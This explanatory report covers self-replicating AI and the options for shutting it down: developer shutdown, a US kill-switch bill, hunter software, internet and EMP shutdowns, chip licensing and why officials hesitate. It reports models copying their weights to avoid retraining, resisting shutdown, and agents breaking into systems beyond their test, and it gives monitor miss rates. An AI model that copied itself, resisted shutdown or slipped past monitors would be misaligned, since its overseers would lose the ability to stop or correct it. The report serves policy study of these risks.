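The 2026 experiments mainly provide evidence about deliberate release, because in all of them people told the AI to spread. Many people could afford the equipment. Air and colleagues put the rent for a chip that can run the smaller Qwen models at one or two dollars an hour, and after the first infection the attacker would be using victims' machines, as Storm's spammers did. Some people would probably be willing to try. Halstead and Righetti note that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. A deliberately released worm could still become an unintended runaway process if it spread beyond its targets, as NotPetya did.

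The evidence that an AI would copy itself without orders is weaker, and most of it comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke the behaviour. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training.

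By December 2025, the AI Security Institute's tests of self-copying had shown no model spontaneously trying to copy itself without such provocation. Models' success rate on those tests had risen from 5 to 60 per cent over the previous two years. OpenAI's agents later attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, which makes the lack of earlier spontaneous attempts less reassuring.

An AI agent might copy itself without being told to, even if it had no wish to survive. For example, an agent with a long task and too little computing power might install a second copy of itself to finish sooner. In a slightly similar case, agents in Palisade's tests sometimes downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it. The operator of an agent that copied itself might learn of it only when a stranger complained, whereas someone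 who releases a worm on purpose knows that it exists and could warn others, as Morris tried to do.

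## Proposals for shutting down an AI that has spread

Nobody has had to shut down an AI that was copying itself across other people's computers, so the proposals are mostly untested. They become more drastic the further the AI has spread. A developer can stop a model that runs only on its own machines with ordinary commands, and a bill in the US Congress would require large developers to keep that ability. For a model that has spread around the world, researchers have examined options as extreme as shutting down the internet and exploding nuclear weapons in space.

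### A model on its developer's machines

To shut down a model completely, a developer has to stop every running copy, get partner companies to stop theirs, and make sure that nobody restarts the model from its stored weights. In Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, written soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and then had to reinstate him, Steve Newman imagines an engineer discovering that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, is secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. OpenAI would have to switch off ChatGPT and several other services, perhaps dozens of separate systems in data centres around the world, and Microsoft would have to switch off its own GPT-4 service. Both companies probably had more copies in internal experiments, and possibly no full list of them. OpenAI had trouble tracking down a model in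 July 2026, when it took ten days to find another version of the one that had attacked Hugging Face.

A developer can also restart a model by mistake. In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and switched it off 16 hours later, because users had manipulated it into writing offensive posts. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It got stuck in a loop and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, to more than 200,000 followers, until Microsoft took it down again. Deleting a model's weights would rule out such accidents but would also destroy evidence that investigators need.

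A developer can shut down its own model at any time, but the US government has no law designed to make it do so. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls instead, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month. A government can therefore already get an online model shut down if the developer complies, but using a law not designed for this may cut off far more people than the order covers.

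Developers are also trying to speed up their own shutdown procedures. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. But an automatic switch can act only on what its monitors detect. Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system caught eight of them every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 on only some runs.

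The software company MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to halt a single request or every agent in a company. It works even if the agent ignores instructions, so it would have been useful to Summer Yue, who had to run to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her email. But it can't stop an agent from using stolen credentials that the operator doesn't know about.

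### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced a bill to give the government a purpose-built power. They were Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The main terms of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) are:

| Subject | What the bill provides |
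|---|---|
| Models | Those that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices |
| Companies | Those that offer such a model to others, for instance as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Required abilities | Stopping the model, cutting off some or all of its users, and shutting it down |
| Incidents | The model sabotages a lawful shutdown, hides its actions or abilities from monitors, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or unintentionally kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage |
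| Reporting | Within 15 days of the company learning of an incident |
| Fines | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order |

After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would verify. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the order would stand. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

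In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that export law gave officials only two options, doing nothing or forcing a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. He compares his bill to require a kill switch to the laws that let regulators recall contaminated food and unsafe cars. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their models. Those voters might still object to losing a model they use every day, as GPT-4o's users did.

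The press release says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June suspension, but the bill's text may not cover either. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that the agents left the test when they left their sandboxes, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but officials would have to settle that question during an emergency. The June suspension may also fall outside the bill, because the worry then was that users could get around a model's safeguards, and nobody had reported the model pursuing a goal of its own. The emergency power also applies only after an incident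 has occurred, whereas Lieu's article describes it as covering any model that "poses a catastrophic risk".

Two weeks is also a long time to wait for a report, since the agents' attack on Hugging Face began and ended within a week. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in more than $20 million a day, so the fines might not force it to obey an order quickly. The government could also go to court, but DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) observes that the scheme would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. A developer that only publishes weights probably falls outside the bill.

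At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress convened on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but their prospects may be better, since Democrats will control the House and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post there. On 1 December, Lieu also outlined a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure, which he planned to release by the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*).

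### When the switch is the target

Opponents think the bill could do more harm than good. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, dismisses the bill as policy inspired by science fiction.

A serious objection is that attackers could target the kill switch. If hospitals, banks and phone companies rely on one model, anyone who controls its switch can disrupt them all at once. An attacker could also disable the switch before launching another attack. In July, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the service that responders later had to cut off.

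The bill limits this danger by letting each company keep its own switch instead of creating a master switch in a government office. An attacker who got hold of one company's switch could stop only that company's models. Forged orders and stolen passwords would still be a risk. A company could require two employees to approve every shutdown, but that would slow the response.

Any company that runs a model online can already turn it off, and attackers can already try to abuse that ability. That risk is a better reason to guard the switch and give essential services a backup than to have no switch. The bill tells officials to consider moving those services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

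### Sending software after the AI

Ordering the developer to shut down an AI does not stop copies on other people's computers. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do about an AI that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He examines three options that might have global reach and that the country could perhaps carry out quickly and alone, leaving out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

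One option is to release software that spreads the way the AI did. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto the computers the AI was using and run useless calculations on them, leaving the AI less computing power. "Hunter/killer AI" would break into the same computers and delete the rogue AI.

Breaking into computers might be easy for a hunter program, since the rogue AI would already have shown that software can do it. Defenders could also run the hunter on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. The difficulty is that the hunter needs enough independence to outwit an opponent that adapts, and Vermeer suspects that a program that independent might not stay under human control.

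This option would do less damage than an internet shutdown or a nuclear pulse, but it could start a second runaway process. Health workers had a similar problem when they fought polio outbreaks with live vaccine, which sometimes started new outbreaks. A kill switch inside the vermin would let people end them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first, so Vermeer treats it as optional. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. Nobody has built one for this purpose and shown that it works.

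### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to send out new copies or coordinate existing ones. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

| Target | What the United States would have to do | How an AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, by which networks tell one another which addresses they can reach | Take control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably based abroad | Set up routes through smaller networks |
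| The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Take control of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States | Use the numerical addresses directly, or saved copies of the directory |
| Physical connections | Disconnect more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and some 600 undersea cables | Use satellites, private cables and links within countries |

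The domain name system is the most practical target, because the only three organisations outside the United States that run its root servers are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly to the United States. But computers keep copies of recent lookups, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. That delay would matter little against an AI worm that took days to double, but a fast one could reach most of its targets before lookups failed. An AI also needs website names less than people do.

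Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and some important groups of cables might be enough to disrupt most traffic, though this would probably slow the AI down without isolating it.

Shutting down the internet would cause enormous collateral damage, since banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces all use it. The shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove every copy and organise that work without the internet. In 1988, sites that disconnected to keep out the Morris worm missed the instructions for removing it.

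### Nuclear explosions in space

Vermeer's last resort is to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on. A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long and burn out small components connected to it.

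The effect is weaker inside a building. Metal walls without windows reduce the pulse about tenfold, so the same antenna would receive only about 50 volts. The large data centres that would be the main targets may be especially well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to power lines, which would cut off electricity to the AI and everyone else. Vermeer doubts that anyone could know how a pulse would affect real equipment without setting one off.

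Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 warheads. They could not all be detonated at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, the attack could also weaken people's ability to fight back more than it weakened the AI. Vermeer accepts that the option could make sense if humanity's survival were at stake, but doubts that all the conditions for success would ever hold at once.

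### How governments could lose the chance to act

Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, which makes planning and prevention more important. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how prevention could become impossible if governments lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide they want to. He is not the Barnett who criticised AI analogies.

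He argues that governments need to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. Deleting a finished model would not reassure other countries, because training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

Under the plan Barnett considers, governments would ban training above a set amount of computing power and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that might make the limit useless, and inspect one another's facilities. People could keep using existing models. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. Several developments could make such a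 plan unworkable:

| Development | How it would weaken the plan | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to places nobody tracks | People could train models in secret | With difficulty |
| Training methods improve | Smaller groups of chips would be enough | Almost impossible |
| Someone publishes a dangerous model's weights | Governments would have to police even small groups of chips | Almost impossible |
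| Society comes to depend on AI | Restraint would cost more and meet more opposition | With difficulty |
| Countries refuse inspections | Rivals could not trust one another to comply | Yes |

Better training methods may be the hardest problem to deal with. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, ten would be enough in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or about 20 months at the fastest. Limits on computing power would therefore help for only a few years unless governments also restricted research, which is harder to inspect than a data centre.

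Barnett recommends acting early because, he admits, nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how much restriction is enough. His definition of a dangerous model is also broad, because it includes models that people could modify to help build a dangerous one. But his immediate recommendations are milder than a halt. They include tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. A register of chips would be useful even to a government that never limited training, because responders could use it to find where an escaped AI could be running.

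### Chips as a choke point

Chips are an attractive control point because a small number of factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for specialised memory and manufacturing equipment. Barnett wants governments to keep that equipment out of countries that would be unlikely to accept inspections, and to encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He also suggests building chips that work only if they securely report their location.

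In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios. If the issuing authority stopped renewing the licences, the chips would stop working wherever they were, even if their owner refused to cooperate. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to defeat, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use them.

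If each licence lasted 30 days, an AI could keep running for up to 30 days after the authority decided to stop it. One-day licences would cut that to at most a day, but an outage of the licensing service lasting more than a day would also stop the chips used by every hospital and business. Anyone who stole the authority's secret key could issue licences for the AI's chips, and a government that controlled the authority could threaten to withhold licences from its rivals.

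Licences also don't affect chips sold without the mechanism, and small models may eventually spread on cheap household devices. Licences would be most useful against a large model that needs many recent chips. Even then, the authority would have to identify the chips the model was using or switch off everyone's.

### Why people may not press the button

Even if a shutdown switch works, someone has to be willing to use it. Newman thinks the people in charge would probably hesitate, because a shutdown is certain to immediately hurt employees, shareholders and customers they know, while it protects everyone else from a disaster that may never happen. They can usually make a reasonable case for waiting for more evidence, so delays add up until someone has to decide in a crisis. In 2005, the mayor of New Orleans did not order everyone to leave until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived. More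 than 70,000 people could not get out, and hundreds died.

Acting in time can look like a mistake afterwards. Newman points out that if NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that the cold weather was dangerous.

Dependence makes the decision harder, as a simple calculation shows. If *p* is the probability that an AI will cause a disaster, *H* is the harm it would do and *C* is the cost of a shutdown that would prevent it, shutting down is worthwhile when

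*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost $100 billion and a shutdown $1 billion. Shutting down the AI is then worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 1 per cent. If the economy comes to rely on the AI and a shutdown would cost $20 billion, the probability has to exceed 20 per cent, and officials may need weeks to gather evidence that strong. The job is also thankless, because an official who correctly orders the $1 billion shutdown at a 2 per cent risk will seem to have been wrong 98 times out of 100.

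Altman's return is weak evidence for Newman's view. One reader commented on the article that the board failed because it gave no convincing reason for firing him, and that switching off an AI would work if there were a good reason. Newman himself thinks the board acted hastily and explained itself badly. Companies have also switched off models quickly, as Microsoft did with Tay and Anthropic did in June 2026. But Tay was less than a day old and Anthropic's two models were new, so not many people can have depended on them yet.

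Newman recommends giving the decision to shut down an AI to an independent body, like the safety officer who can destroy a rocket that veers off course. Officials would agree on clear criteria beforehand, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers, and rehearse the shutdown. Companies would not use an AI in critical systems if it might have to be shut down, and the economy would not rely too heavily on any one model.

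RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants rehearsed the decision-making but not the technical work. Newman calls shutdown "an extremely questionable safety plan" even with all of his safeguards in place.

### The case that shutdown would work

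The best reason for optimism is that AI runs on physical machines. A powerful model needs advanced chips, and Barnett reports that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres. Each has an owner whom a government can order to shut it down, and a power supply that engineers can disconnect even if the AI has changed the passwords. If authorities know which machines to target, Vermeer thinks cutting power to a group of data centres, or even a region, would be better than any of his three global options.

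An AI's need for electricity also gives defenders a lasting advantage. Vermeer's worst case assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, but for now data centres rely on people to supply their power and replace broken equipment. An AI that frightened those people would risk losing the power and repairs it needs. Closing only the largest sites could also bring the reproduction number *R* below 1, because the remaining copies would have much less computing power for planning attacks and spreading. People would then have time to search for those copies.

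In controlled tests, some models have acted to prevent their own shutdown, according to a supporter of the bill quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Cutting the power would work despite such resistance, but only where defenders know the AI is running. They might also have to cut off thousands of other customers of the same data centre, or persuade another country to act.

Physical shutdown is therefore most promising soon after an escape, while the copies are few and running in large data centres at known locations. It becomes much harder once people have their own copies. A few chips in a country that refuses to cooperate could keep one copy running, and that copy could spread again when the data centres reopened.
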